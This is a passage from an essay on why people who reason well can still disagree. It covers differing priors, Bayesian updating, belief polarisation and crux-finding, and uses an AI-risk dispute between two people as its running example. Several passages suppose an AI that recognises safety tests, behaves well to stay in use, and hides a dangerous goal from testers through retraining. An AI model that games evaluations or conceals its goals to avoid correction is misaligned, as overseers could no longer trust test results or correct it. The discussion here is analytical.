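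If the parties trust each other and each accepts that the other updates correctly, the remaining possible explanation for their disagreement is that they have different priors. The diagnosis of different priors therefore depends on ruling out the other explanations. Aumann thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are in effect exchanging information, but not when the differences between their priors are "innate".

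Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic in practice. They observe that disagreements about whether a project is worthwhile often survive thorough briefing and joint deliberation. The economist John Harsanyi defended the assumption, arguing that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. On his view, Ruth and Anton still have information they haven't shared with each other.

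### Hanson on where priors come from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson tried to show that differing priors are hard to defend even if probability theory allows them. His argument concerns what a person can consistently believe about the origin of her own prior.

Two astronomers know the same cosmological data and disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Let one of them, Clara, give it 80% and the other, David, 20% (the figures and names are invented). Hanson asks Clara to imagine a time before she had any prior, when she could still wonder which one nature would give her. He calls her beliefs at that imaginary time her "pre-prior". His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that her actual prior should be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the fact that nature handed out these particular priors:

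q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here E is the event in question, p₁ is Clara's prior, p₂ is David's, and q is Clara's pre-prior.

The condition has to hold however nature assigns the priors. Clara's pre-prior must therefore give an infinite universe 80% if she gets 80% and David gets 20%, and 20% if nature swaps them. Suppose Clara thinks the chance of a swap doesn't depend on the size of the universe. Learning who got which prior would then tell her nothing about the universe's size, so her pre-prior would have to give an infinite universe the same probability in both cases, which contradicts the condition.

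To keep her prior, Clara must believe that she would have leaned towards an infinite universe only in situations where an infinite universe was more likely. She must also believe that David's prior had no such connection with the truth except through hers. Hanson thinks ordinary science gives little support to such beliefs. If a gene inclines people towards optimism, siblings inherit it by chance, according to Mendel's rules, and not because optimism is warranted. Culture doesn't obviously connect priors to the truth any better. Hanson's title comes from his conclusion that people with different priors must disagree about where those priors came from.

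The least answered objection is to pre-rationality itself. Clara never was a mind without a prior, and it isn't obvious why she should defer to the beliefs of an imaginary one. Any judgment she makes about the process that shaped her will rely on beliefs that the process gave her, and justification has to start somewhere. Hanson lets her use background knowledge, such as genetics, that no such earlier self could have had. This makes the condition usable, but it doesn't show that a rational person must obey it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a sympathetic review, calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration.

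The argument can also show that something is wrong without showing what to believe instead. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose programmer was drunk when he set its "optimism" parameter, which runs from −100 (it expects disaster everywhere) to +100 (it expects heaven). Once the AI learns this, it should presumably stop relying on its setting. It could try to agree with the other versions of itself that the programmer might have made, but if most of their settings are silly, the average may be silly too.

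Hanson's argument also applies to fewer disputes than it seems to. Suppose Ruth once worked in computer security and watched people break systems that their designers had thought safe, while Anton spent those years fixing industrial machinery. In Hanson's terms these experiences are information, not priors, so the argument doesn't count against the disagreement they produce. But if Ruth says that she and Anton simply start from different places, Anton can still fairly ask why her starting place is a better guide to AI than his, and she can ask him the same.

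### 20% and 0.12%

Suppose the priors do differ and nobody can say why. The claim is now that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of comparable severity. Ruth gives it a probability of 20% and Anton gives it 0.12%, the figures from two opposed groups of forecasters in a study described later. Ruth's odds are 0.25 and Anton's are 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 0.0012, so her odds are about 208 times his.

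New evidence arrives, and they agree completely about its likelihood ratio. Each multiplies their odds by the same number, so the 208 stays where it was:

(0.25 × LR) / (0.0012 × LR) ≈ 208

No evidence whose meaning they agree on can change that ratio. Their probabilities do change, though, and the gap between them behaves strangely.

| Likelihood ratio both accept | Ruth | Anton | Gap in percentage points |
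|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (against) | 2.4% | 0.01% | 2.4 |
| 1 (a restatement) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 10 to 1 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 58 to 1 | 94% | 6.5% | 87 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.96% | 92% | 7.6 |

Strong evidence of 10 to 1 in favour moves both sides towards the claim, but it also widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 70. The gap grows until the evidence reaches about 58 to 1, then shrinks.

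Ruth and Anton have each multiplied their odds by ten, but they could easily misread each other's response. Ruth, who has gone from 20% to 71%, sees Anton move only from 0.12% to 1.2% and might think he is refusing to face the facts. Anton sees her rise fifty points because of one result. If they reported odds instead of percentages, they could quickly check that both had changed by the same factor.

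In his work on voters, the political scientist Bullock concludes that learning need not bring Bayesians into agreement, and that a failure to converge does not prove bias. A debate in which both sides responded perfectly could therefore score badly if we judge it by whether their percentages moved closer together.

The table is also mildly encouraging. Three independent results, each favoring the same side by ten to one, would raise Anton's probability from 0.12% to 55%. That is a lot of evidence, but engineers and doctors often have more. But the calculation assumes that Ruth and Anton agree on how strong the evidence from each result is.

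### When they disagree about the test

A laboratory's new model passes a safety test. Ruth and Anton agree that a safe model would pass 90% of the time. Anton thinks an unsafe model would pass only 30% of the time. Ruth thinks an unsafe model would probably recognise the test and behave safely, so she puts its chance of passing at 90% too.

If both start at 50% that this model is unsafe, differing priors don't affect the comparison. For Anton, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 30/90, so his odds fall from 1 to 1/3 and his probability to 25%. Ruth's ratio is 90/90, so she stays at 50%. If the model passes five such tests and Anton treats each pass as independent evidence, his probability falls to about 0.4%, while Ruth's is still 50%. A failure wouldn't have changed her probability either, because she thinks safe and unsafe models fail equally often.

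They began with the same probability and saw the same results, but they ended far apart. More data might not bring them together. As Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) explain in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees only that two people who agree about which events have zero probability will eventually make the same predictions about the frequency of future observations. This is called the merging of opinions. The two must agree about zero-probability events because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio remain zero.

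The opinions that merge are those about observations. If the laboratory tests a thousand models and 900 pass, Ruth and Anton will both expect about 900 of the next thousand to pass. Anton will conclude that nearly all the models are safe, because by his figures even a modest number of unsafe ones would have lowered the pass rate. Ruth will learn nothing about how many are safe, because she expected 900 passes however many were safe. They will agree about what future tests will show but still disagree about whether the models are dangerous, which is what they care about.

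Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the parties are almost certain what the evidence means. In their example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch a long run of signals. In the textbook version, both know how often each signal appears in each state, so they eventually learn the state and agree. The economists then add a very small doubt about those frequencies. Suppose Ruth is nearly sure that a certain signal appears very close to 70% of the time in state A and 30% in state B, while Anton is equally sure of 72% and 28%. Each also leaves a tiny probability that the signals mean nothing.

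If the signal turns up 70% of the time in the long run, Ruth becomes almost certain of state A. But 70% is outside the narrow ranges that Anton expected, so he concludes that the signals most likely mean nothing and goes back to his prior. At 72%, Anton becomes almost certain of state A and Ruth goes back to her prior. If their priors were 1/3 and 2/3, they remain at least 1/3 apart however long they watch. Both can foresee this disagreement, since each is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other won't.

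Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every textbook model some vanishingly small doubt of this kind produces lasting disagreement, but they don't prove that all small doubts do. In their main class of examples, the outcome depends on how quickly the probability a person assigns to a surprising frequency falls as the surprise gets larger. Agreement is fragile if that probability falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives if it falls very fast, as in a normal distribution. They also find that beliefs can come close together for long periods before they diverge again.

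A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers in it would impress her, and one with five would impress her more. If a candidate had two thousand, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, a very long run of perfect safety results might make a careful inspector trust the test less.

### When the same evidence pushes people apart

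So far, Ruth's and Anton's probabilities have moved in the same direction, or one of them has stayed the same. Psychologists have also reported belief polarisation, in which two people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own view. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this need not be irrational, though many had thought it plainly was.

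Two people can't polarise if the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true and they agree on how it does. They share a likelihood ratio, so they move in the same direction whatever their priors. Jern and colleagues prove that they can polarise if another factor also affects the evidence and they have different beliefs about that factor. For example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the better player. Bob believes that Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

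Jern and colleagues apply this to the best-known polarisation experiment, published by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one of which reported that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Afterwards the supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and the opponents believed in it less. Jern and colleagues suggest that readers may have suspected researchers of finding what the experts of the day expected, and may have thought that expert opinion was against their own view.

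In their figures, Alice gives deterrence an 80% probability and thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts support it. If the experts are right, a study points towards the truth 90% of the time. If they are wrong, their bias cancels out the truth and a study is equally likely to point either way. The conflicting pair of studies is therefore more probable if the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) than if they are right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Alice takes the conflict as evidence that the experts are wrong and, since she thinks they probably deny deterrence, as evidence for deterrence. Her likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises her probability of deterrence from 80% to 88%. Bob starts with the reverse probabilities, and his falls from 20% to 12%.

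Jern and colleagues claim only that the published data can't rule out that people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like this. To get better evidence, they ran their own experiment with 417 people recruited online and four made-up diseases in two classes. Each participant saw a chart of how common the diseases were, said which class they thought a patient's disease belonged to and how sure they were, and then saw two contradictory test results. The researchers chose the results so that correct reasoning would make people more certain in one condition, make them less certain in another, and leave their certainty unchanged in a control condition.

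People tended to move the right way, but many didn't. In one version the researchers first asked which of the two tests was more likely to be accurate. Of those who should have become more certain, 43% did, against 22% in the control condition. When the researchers didn't ask this, the most common response in the same condition was to become less certain, which was wrong. Jern and colleagues call this qualified support, which seems right. The experiment shows that polarisation can arise over a question nobody has feelings about, but not how much of the polarisation over the death penalty or AI arises in the same way.

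Another of their cases is closer to Ruth and Anton's. In 1991, Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that operators safely contained. The supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents surer that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns and cared whether people could contain them, while the opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. If a laboratory catches a model misbehaving and fixes it, Anton will count one more corrected fault, and Ruth will wonder how many others nobody caught. Both can be updating correctly, because they hold different views of how faults relate to disasters.

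### The rival explanation

Many psychologists would give a simpler explanation, motivated reasoning, in which people interpret information in ways that favour the conclusion they want to be true. Anton may enjoy building things and not want to hear that they could kill people. Ruth has spent her career on a danger and might find it hard to learn that the danger wasn't real.

Much of what people cite as proof of motivated reasoning fits the Bayesian account equally well. Participants in the death-penalty experiment rated the study they agreed with as better conducted, by around 2.5 points on a 17-point scale, but it can be sensible to trust a surprising study less. Lord and colleagues conceded this, giving reports of miraculous virgin births as an example. They objected to participants then using the evidence they had marked down to strengthen the belief that had made them mark it down. Jern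 and colleagues reply that their own correct reasoner does the same in the disease experiment, although it never completely discards the less likely result. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, likewise argues that polarisation needn't reflect irrationality in any individual.

To tell the two explanations apart, it would help to see how a person responds to every possible result, because both are consistent with persistent disagreement and with polarisation after a single piece of evidence. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. They call this "inevitable belief reinforcement", and no correct use of probability can produce it. Suppose Ruth is at 20% and says that a pass would raise her to 30%, since it would show how well the model hides, and that a failure would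 raise her to 40%. Whatever chance she gives to a pass, her expected probability after the test is at least 30%, so she can't coherently be at 20% now.

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst looks for the same thing over longer periods. He points out that a standard Bayesian can't expect her own opinion to move in a particular direction. An onlooker who knows what evidence is coming may be able to predict that she and her opponent will polarise, as in the models of Jern and colleagues, but she can't predict it herself. Real people often can predict how their own opinions will move. Dorst had a book by Steven Pinker and one by Thomas Piketty on his shelf, and could tell that Pinker's would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty's less. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford, where most students accepted a distinction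 in the theory of meaning, and Harvard, where most rejected it. He had no view, but could predict which one he would acquire at each place. A young researcher choosing between a safety institute and an AI company can probably make the same kind of prediction.

If opinions drift in ways their owners could have predicted, the standard Bayesian account is wrong about those people. That doesn't prove motivated reasoning. Dorst thinks such drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous. In his word puzzle, you see a few letters and some blanks and have to decide whether any word fits. If you find a word, you know the answer is yes. If you don't, there may be no such word or you may have missed it, so you stay close to 50%. Your confidence rises a lot when you succeed and falls only a little when you fail, so you could have predicted that it would rise on average over many puzzles. Each search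 was still worth making, because you expected it to make you more accurate.

The same could happen with arguments. If Ruth finds it easier to spot flaws in reassuring arguments than in alarming ones, she will drift towards alarm without wanting to. Dorst's explanation and motivated reasoning would then predict the same drift, so watching her won't show which is right, but an experiment might. Researchers could take people with no stake in a question, randomly give half of them a reason to want one answer, and show everyone the same evidence. If the two groups then read it differently, the random assignment would mean that wanting an answer caused the difference. If they read it alike but drifted towards the side whose flaws were harder to spot, that would favour Dorst.

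Nobody can randomly reassign Ruth's career, so the practical check for her and Anton is the one with the roulette wheel. Before the next safety test, each would have to write down how likely they think a pass is and what their probability would be after each result. Years of transcripts can't replace this, because they record what the two said about the results afterwards.

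## How to find the premise the two sides disagree about

Writing down predictions before a safety test helps Ruth and Anton only if the test bears on the premise they disagree about, and they have never identified it. They could look for it in the record of what they have already said, or hold a conversation meant to bring it out. Searching the record takes less effort, so it makes sense to start there.

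### Labelling the turns

Take a written exchange and give each turn one or more of these labels:

- New premise: a claim the speaker has not made before.
- New inference: a conclusion the speaker draws from claims already made.
- Answer: a response to the other person's reason for rejecting something.
- Restatement: a rejected position repeated with the objection still unanswered.

Questions and paraphrases don't need a label. After labeling the rest, a reader can go back to the beginning and find the first premise that one person rejected and the other didn't then defend. The earliest one matters most because later disagreements often depend on it. If someone rejected an inference, the reader can look for the unstated premise that would make it work.

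The last step is to work out whether the disagreement is about a definition, a fact, causes or values, because that determines what could help resolve it. More data, for example, won't help two people who use a word in different senses. The disagreement is about a definition if it disappears when both people replace the disputed word with what they mean by it. It is about a fact if somebody could settle it by looking something up or observing how things are now. It is about causes if the two people disagree about what leads to what, including what will happen in future. It is about values if they would still disagree after agreeing on everything that will happen.

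Anton accepts Ruth's premise that intelligence can serve almost any goal but rejects what she infers from it. She therefore needs another premise, something like "training often gives a system goals that its engineers did not choose". She has never stated this premise, so Anton has never had the chance to accept or reject it. It is a claim about causes, and she cannot establish it by explaining again that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Anton's argument from boilers to AI also depends on an unstated premise, that people can see when an AI system has gone wrong, and Ruth disputes that premise.

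A supporter of Ruth's will tend to see answers where a supporter of Anton's sees restatements, so one reader from each side should label the turns independently. If they disagree on most turns, the labels reflect the readers' sympathies more than the content of the exchange.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on messy abstractions

In late 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky over text chat about how AI might develop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the complete chat with very light editing, so it is good material for practice. On 14 September the two men discussed whether messy detail weakens a high-level abstraction.

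They had two abstractions in mind. The first, recursive self-improvement, is the idea that an AI that gets better at designing AI could improve itself repeatedly. The second is "consequentialism", which they use to mean choosing actions by their expected outcomes. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that self-improvement would make AI powerful very fast. Engineers later built powerful systems without self-improvement, by training large neural networks with a great deal of computing power.

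Ngo opens with a new premise, that powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world, and says Yudkowsky's early writing made too little allowance for this. He wants to infer that Yudkowsky's present argument from consequentialism may have the same weakness. Yudkowsky answers that this truism "tells you very little" unless one can say in which direction the mess will push. He adds another premise, that his mistake had been to think about one interesting way for AI to advance and miss a more boring one. Ngo replies that the mess does push in a predictable direction, towards the abstraction not applying.

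Yudkowsky rejects that. He says good abstractions still hold in a messy world, and his was about a different subject. If a company fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app, he argues, that doesn't discredit a theory about how to serve a million users. Ngo replies that the difference seems "mainly semantic" to him, and he doesn't defend his claim about the direction of the mess. That claim is the first premise in the passage that one of them rejects and the other leaves undefended.

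The disagreement is about causes, though Ngo's reply treats it as one about definitions. It remains when the disputed words are replaced, because the two explanations of why the old abstraction failed imply different probabilities for the next case. If it failed because messy detail generally erodes abstractions, consequentialism will probably suffer too. Its failure is much weaker evidence against consequentialism if the cause was that events depended on something other than the abstraction's subject.

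Yudkowsky answers that we learn different lessons from a wrong argument about the right subject than from a right argument about the wrong subject. When Ngo tries to paraphrase this, Yudkowsky corrects him. He thinks it is reasonable to suspect another surprising revolution in AI, but he objects to expecting a particular one with particular benefits, which he likens to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

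A few minutes later, Ngo points out that Yudkowsky's argument works only if nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, a premise Yudkowsky had left implicit. "Sure," Yudkowsky replies, adding that people should learn to say such things out loud. They now agree that the argument needs this premise but disagree about how probable the premise is. Ngo infers that any surprising revolution would make it harder to believe, even if nobody knows which revolution to expect. Yudkowsky comes closest to restating his position when he suggests that his earlier remarks about preparing for a "miracle" already cover the point, but he also asks why Ngo suspects a surprise there in particular.

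Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "miracle." Ngo had taken it to mean an event of negligible probability, so he hadn't read Yudkowsky's advice to stay open to miracles as practical advice. Yudkowsky says that such events would not be much use in plans. When pressed for a number, he says only that the chance of a miracle saving humanity is below 10%. They also disagree about what Yudkowsky used to claim, which anyone can check in his old essays. He says he never claimed that self-improvement would bring AI up to human level, only that it would take AI much further afterwards.

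By the end, Ngo is "significantly less confident" about how much they disagree on AI cognition. Yudkowsky describes the remaining disagreement: "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." Ngo thinks this is partly right. In about forty minutes, they have dealt with a definition, a fact and a cause while hardly restating their positions. The remaining question is much narrower than whether abstractions are messy.

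### When a turn changes the subject

Some turns fit none of the labels because they concern a different question. In the 2023 Munk debate, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio defended the statement that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Afterwards, a researcher who sided with Tegmark and Bengio listed five ways the two sides had talked past each other.

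LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people will solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Fires rarely spread through whole cities now, so an outside observer can call the danger small, but a fire chief can't, because fire departments are part of the reason it is small. The speakers also drifted into arguing about when dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models would lead to it, although the motion specified neither a date nor a type of AI. They moved from whether the threat exists to what governments should do about it. Mitchell's argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, was about priorities. Speakers on both sides also chose arguments partly for the impression they would leave.

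Mitchell's point about distraction also comes close to assuming its conclusion. If AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction within fifty years, attention to that risk would hardly be a distraction, so the argument mainly appeals to people who already think the chance is negligible. People can still reasonably ask how to divide attention between problems, but they need some estimate of the risk first.

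"Change of subject" is a useful fifth label, because a reader who labels such turns as answers will look for the dividing premise in the wrong place. The remedy is to return to the motion. The same researcher guessed that the most important difference with LeCun was over whether LeCun knows, in outline, how to build an obedient AI with human-level ability. If he doesn't, his argument that good people's AIs will stop bad people's AIs may fail too, because there may be no good AIs. This is an opponent's guess, so LeCun would have to confirm that his view depends on knowing how to build such an AI.

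### Reading hundreds of speakers at once

There are too many public arguments about AI to label by hand. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to look for premises that divide the two sides in the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. The September 2026 version of the study, which updates one from December 2025, covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, up to March 2026.

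DeepSeek and Claude worked independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their outputs with the source and produced the final version. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. From the summaries they extracted 1,943 conclusions with the premises supporting them, and marked each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. The models then paired optimists with pessimists, looked for incompatible premises, and separated "root" disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers resolved the root disagreement.

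For example, they compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. The models traced their disagreement to three questions: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance. Four other disagreements depended on the first question.

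To check the extraction, two doctoral students worked out the reasoning in thirty summaries themselves and then examined what the models had produced. In the November 2025 output, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and they had found arguments that the models missed. In the June 2026 output, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. Those 200 came from the same thirty summaries, so the models might do less well on new ones. The students also worked from machine-written summaries, so they couldn't notice what a summary had left out. Their approval of the chains also doesn't show that the models were right about which premises conflict.

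For existential risk, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The last column below shows what share of the disagreements each kind would make up if that depended only on how often speakers used that kind of premise.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
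| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers disagreed about how things work and what will happen, but seldom about present facts, although they talked about those constantly. In the debate about jobs, too, nearly half of the roots were forecasts. Definitions and values seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, but that sample was too small to be sure.

The models might miss conflicts between values that speakers leave unsaid. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recover unstated premises too, and that experts who spent months arguing face to face also turned out to disagree about causes and forecasts. That reply is fair, but when a model fills in an unstated value, the result is a guess.

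The researchers then had the models group the causal arguments on each side, and matched the two sets by hand. They concluded that the dispute over existential risk is about "design versus emergence". Optimists treat AI as a product whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while pessimists treat it as a process that can produce abilities and goals nobody foresaw. Some optimists argue that AI lacks dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design it. The label is the researchers' interpretation, but it fits Ruth and Anton well. Ruth's unstated premise, that training often gives a system goals its engineers did not choose, is a claim of emergence, and Anton's boilers are a case of design.

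Podcast guests mostly talk to the host, not to each other. The method can therefore show where two arguments conflict, but the speakers have to talk to each other to find out how each would respond to the other's objection.

### Restating the other person's view

Before arguing, Ruth can put Anton's view in her own words and ask him whether she has it right, revising until he says yes. She might begin with "You think AI is just another machine, so people will fix it." Anton says no. He thinks AI is quite unlike other machines, but that companies will look for faults and fix them because they lose money when their products misbehave. Ruth corrects her summary, and he accepts it. She has spent years attacking a comparison between AI and other machines, but his argument was about companies' financial incentives.

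A paraphrase can also expose a misunderstanding too small for anyone to suspect. Later in the September conversation, Yudkowsky said that "you" could see a concept such as honour as a way of steering towards a destination. Ngo took "you" to mean the person who has the concept, but Yudkowsky meant someone observing that person. They exchanged several messages about human self-awareness before Ngo noticed.

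The method fails when the listener answers a familiar argument instead of the one the speaker made. A participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion of the transcripts, thought Yudkowsky often matched people's statements to a pattern and replied to the thinking he associated with it, whether or not they were thinking that way. When this happens, the speaker keeps having to say "That isn't my reason." The method also fails when the speaker politely agrees to a vague summary. The problem shows when Ruth still can't predict what Anton will say about a new case, even though he approved her summary.

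In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Ruth and three people who share Anton's view would answer the same questions in writing, all arguing his side. Twenty other people who share his view would then try to pick out the impostor. If they guessed at random, about five would pick Ruth, so she does well if only five or six pick her and badly if fifteen do.

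Ruth might pass the test by learning the vocabulary without the reasons, or by imitating a typical optimist whose reasons differ from Anton's. Asking her to predict Anton's answer to a question they have never discussed can catch this. Passing also doesn't guarantee agreement. Opponents in a forecasting study discussed later could summarise each other's views well and still didn't converge.

### Double crux

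If Ruth and Anton understand each other's reasons, they can ask which of those reasons their views depend on. A claim is a crux for a person if learning the truth about it would substantially change their view of the main question. In *Double crux* (2017), Sabien explained that the two people look for a second statement that they disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

Ruth and Anton first need a statement they disagree about. Their usual slogans don't contradict each other, because capable systems could acquire dangerous goals and people could still correct them. They settle on "AI will cause an existential catastrophe", which Ruth gives a 20% probability and Anton 0.12%.

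Each then asks what would change their mind. Ruth says she would worry far less if training reliably gave systems the goals that engineers intended. Anton imagines learning that it doesn't, and finds that his view would hardly change, because he expects engineers to notice bad goals and fix them. Whether training is reliable in this way is a crux only for Ruth. The premise missing from her argument is that it isn't, and she could have spent another year defending that premise and convinced Anton of it completely without changing his conclusion.

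They try again. Anton says he would lose confidence if a system could hide a dangerous goal from competent testers through repeated rounds of repair. Ruth says she would relax a good deal if no system could. She thinks systems will probably be able to do this and he thinks they almost certainly won't, so they have found a double crux. They write down what each expects in either case (the figures for the crux are invented):

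| | Ruth | Anton |
|---|---|---|
| Systems will be able to hide a dangerous goal | 60% | 2% |
| Catastrophe, if they can | 32% | 5% |
| Catastrophe, if they can't | 2% | 0.02% |
| Catastrophe overall | 20% | 0.12% |

The bottom row is calculated from the others. For Ruth, 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.20, and for Anton, 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0012. If Anton adopted her 60% and changed nothing else, his overall figure would rise to about 3%. If she adopted his 2%, hers would fall to about 2.6%. The crux explains a lot of the gap. But if both learned that systems can hide dangerous goals, Ruth would be at 32% and Anton at 5%, so they also disagree about something else and would have to search for that premise too.

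Some people find it more natural to look for an earlier difference that underlies the disagreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, johnswentworth (2024) imagines two people's models of the world as computer programs that are identical except in one place. He calls that difference a "delta", and it can produce many different conclusions. He traces many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to how alien an AI's internal concepts will be. If they are too alien for anyone to reliably translate a human goal into them, he explains, nearly every technical hope for controlling AI fails at once. A delta is worth looking for when two people seem to disagree about everything, because arguing through their conclusions one at a time would take too long.

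Double crux often fails because no candidate premise matters to both people. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test of how far AI could get in science without general intelligence. Ngo proposed comparing GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence who had studied an economics textbook for a month. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that rearranging sentences about economics has little to do with science. Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do that by repeating points it had read, without being able to do science. Even well-reviewed scientific papers wouldn't have counted against his view, because he didn't trust the reviewers. Ngo didn't find this position unreasonable, but said it made it harder to find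 predictions on which they disagreed. Nate Soares, who was moderating, suggested they identify specific disagreements first and work out later which ones they could bet on.

The sign of this failure is that each candidate stops mattering to one of the two as soon as they state it precisely. There are other ways to fail:

- A person may name a crux on the spot that isn't one. This shows only afterwards, when evidence settles the crux and the person finds a new reason for the old view.
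- A belief may rest on many small reasons, so that losing any one of them changes little. The person will keep answering "I'd move slightly."
- The search may lead back to what counts as evidence, as it did between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky. Two people who disagree about that may have no agreed way to settle any crux they find.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, developed the technique and presented it as unfinished. The essay on CFAR's site called the execution "somewhat in flux", and Sabien later marked a handbook version "Preliminary/tentative". The technique may also work for a simpler reason than the theory suggests, by giving two people something to do together other than try to win. Testing this would require comparing it with conversations in which people agreed only to stop trying to win.

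### Working from inside the other view

After the 2021 conversations, Ngo suspected that more debate with Yudkowsky would keep running into their different attitudes to high-level abstractions. Instead, he proposed to reason from Yudkowsky's view for a while, until he could reach its conclusions himself and explain them in new ways. Those explanations might reveal clearer cruxes.

Anton could try this by assuming that training often gives systems goals nobody chose, then working out what follows. If such a system recognised a safety test, it would behave well to stay in use. Anton can accept that step, but not the next one, where the system keeps its goal through every round of retraining, because he would expect retraining to change the goal. Anton may never have noticed that he held this objection, and Ruth may never have heard it.

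It helps to imagine one complete scenario, because claims that look fine separately may not fit together. A participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* said that showing 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that a number can be both. Another participant warned against relying too much on this test. People had listed the abilities a system would need to play the video game Dota well, such as teamwork and planning in stages, and thought it highly unlikely that one algorithm would show them all. OpenAI then built a system that did, using a fairly standard algorithm. So if Anton can't imagine how the pieces of Ruth's view fit together, he has a reason to ask her, and weak evidence that they don't fit.

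Anton may also construct his own argument for Ruth's conclusion and refute that instead of hers. He can tell he has done this if she doesn't recognise the argument. Sometimes there is no written argument for the conclusion. Yudkowsky told Ngo that to grasp his concept of utility, Ngo would need to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe", such as finding inconsistent choices and working out how to take money from the person who makes them, a few dozen times over. If a view rests on practice of that kind, the person who holds it will think every summary misses something. An outsider then has to do the exercises or judge the view by its predictions.

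### Whether answering people's reasons changes their minds

All these methods assume that Ruth is more likely to change Anton's mind by answering his reasons than by repeating her own. The best-known data on this come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it at some length and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and says why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015.

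Most posters didn't change their view, even though they had asked for arguments against it. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to succeed, but after five rounds they had virtually no chance. None of the 129 challengers who replied to the poster six or more times succeeded. This is what we would expect if long exchanges turn into restatement. However, posters who are easy to persuade also tend to give in early, so mostly stubborn posters would remain in long exchanges whatever the challengers said.

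Tan and colleagues also compared pairs of similar replies to the same post, one of which had won a delta. The best single predictor of success was that the reply used different words from the original post. Perhaps those replies contained something the poster hadn't considered, but the researchers studied the replies' style rather than their reasoning, and they claim no causal explanation for their findings. The 2016 study therefore doesn't show whether the winning replies answered the poster's reasons. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), which uses the same data, reports no known earlier work on whether particular persuasion strategies distinguish the winning arguments.

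In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief of theirs that most experts would reject. The language model GPT-4o then argued against that belief with facts and evidence over two rounds of conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Describing the model as an expert rather than an AI made no detectable difference, so the researchers attribute the drop to the facts the model supplied.

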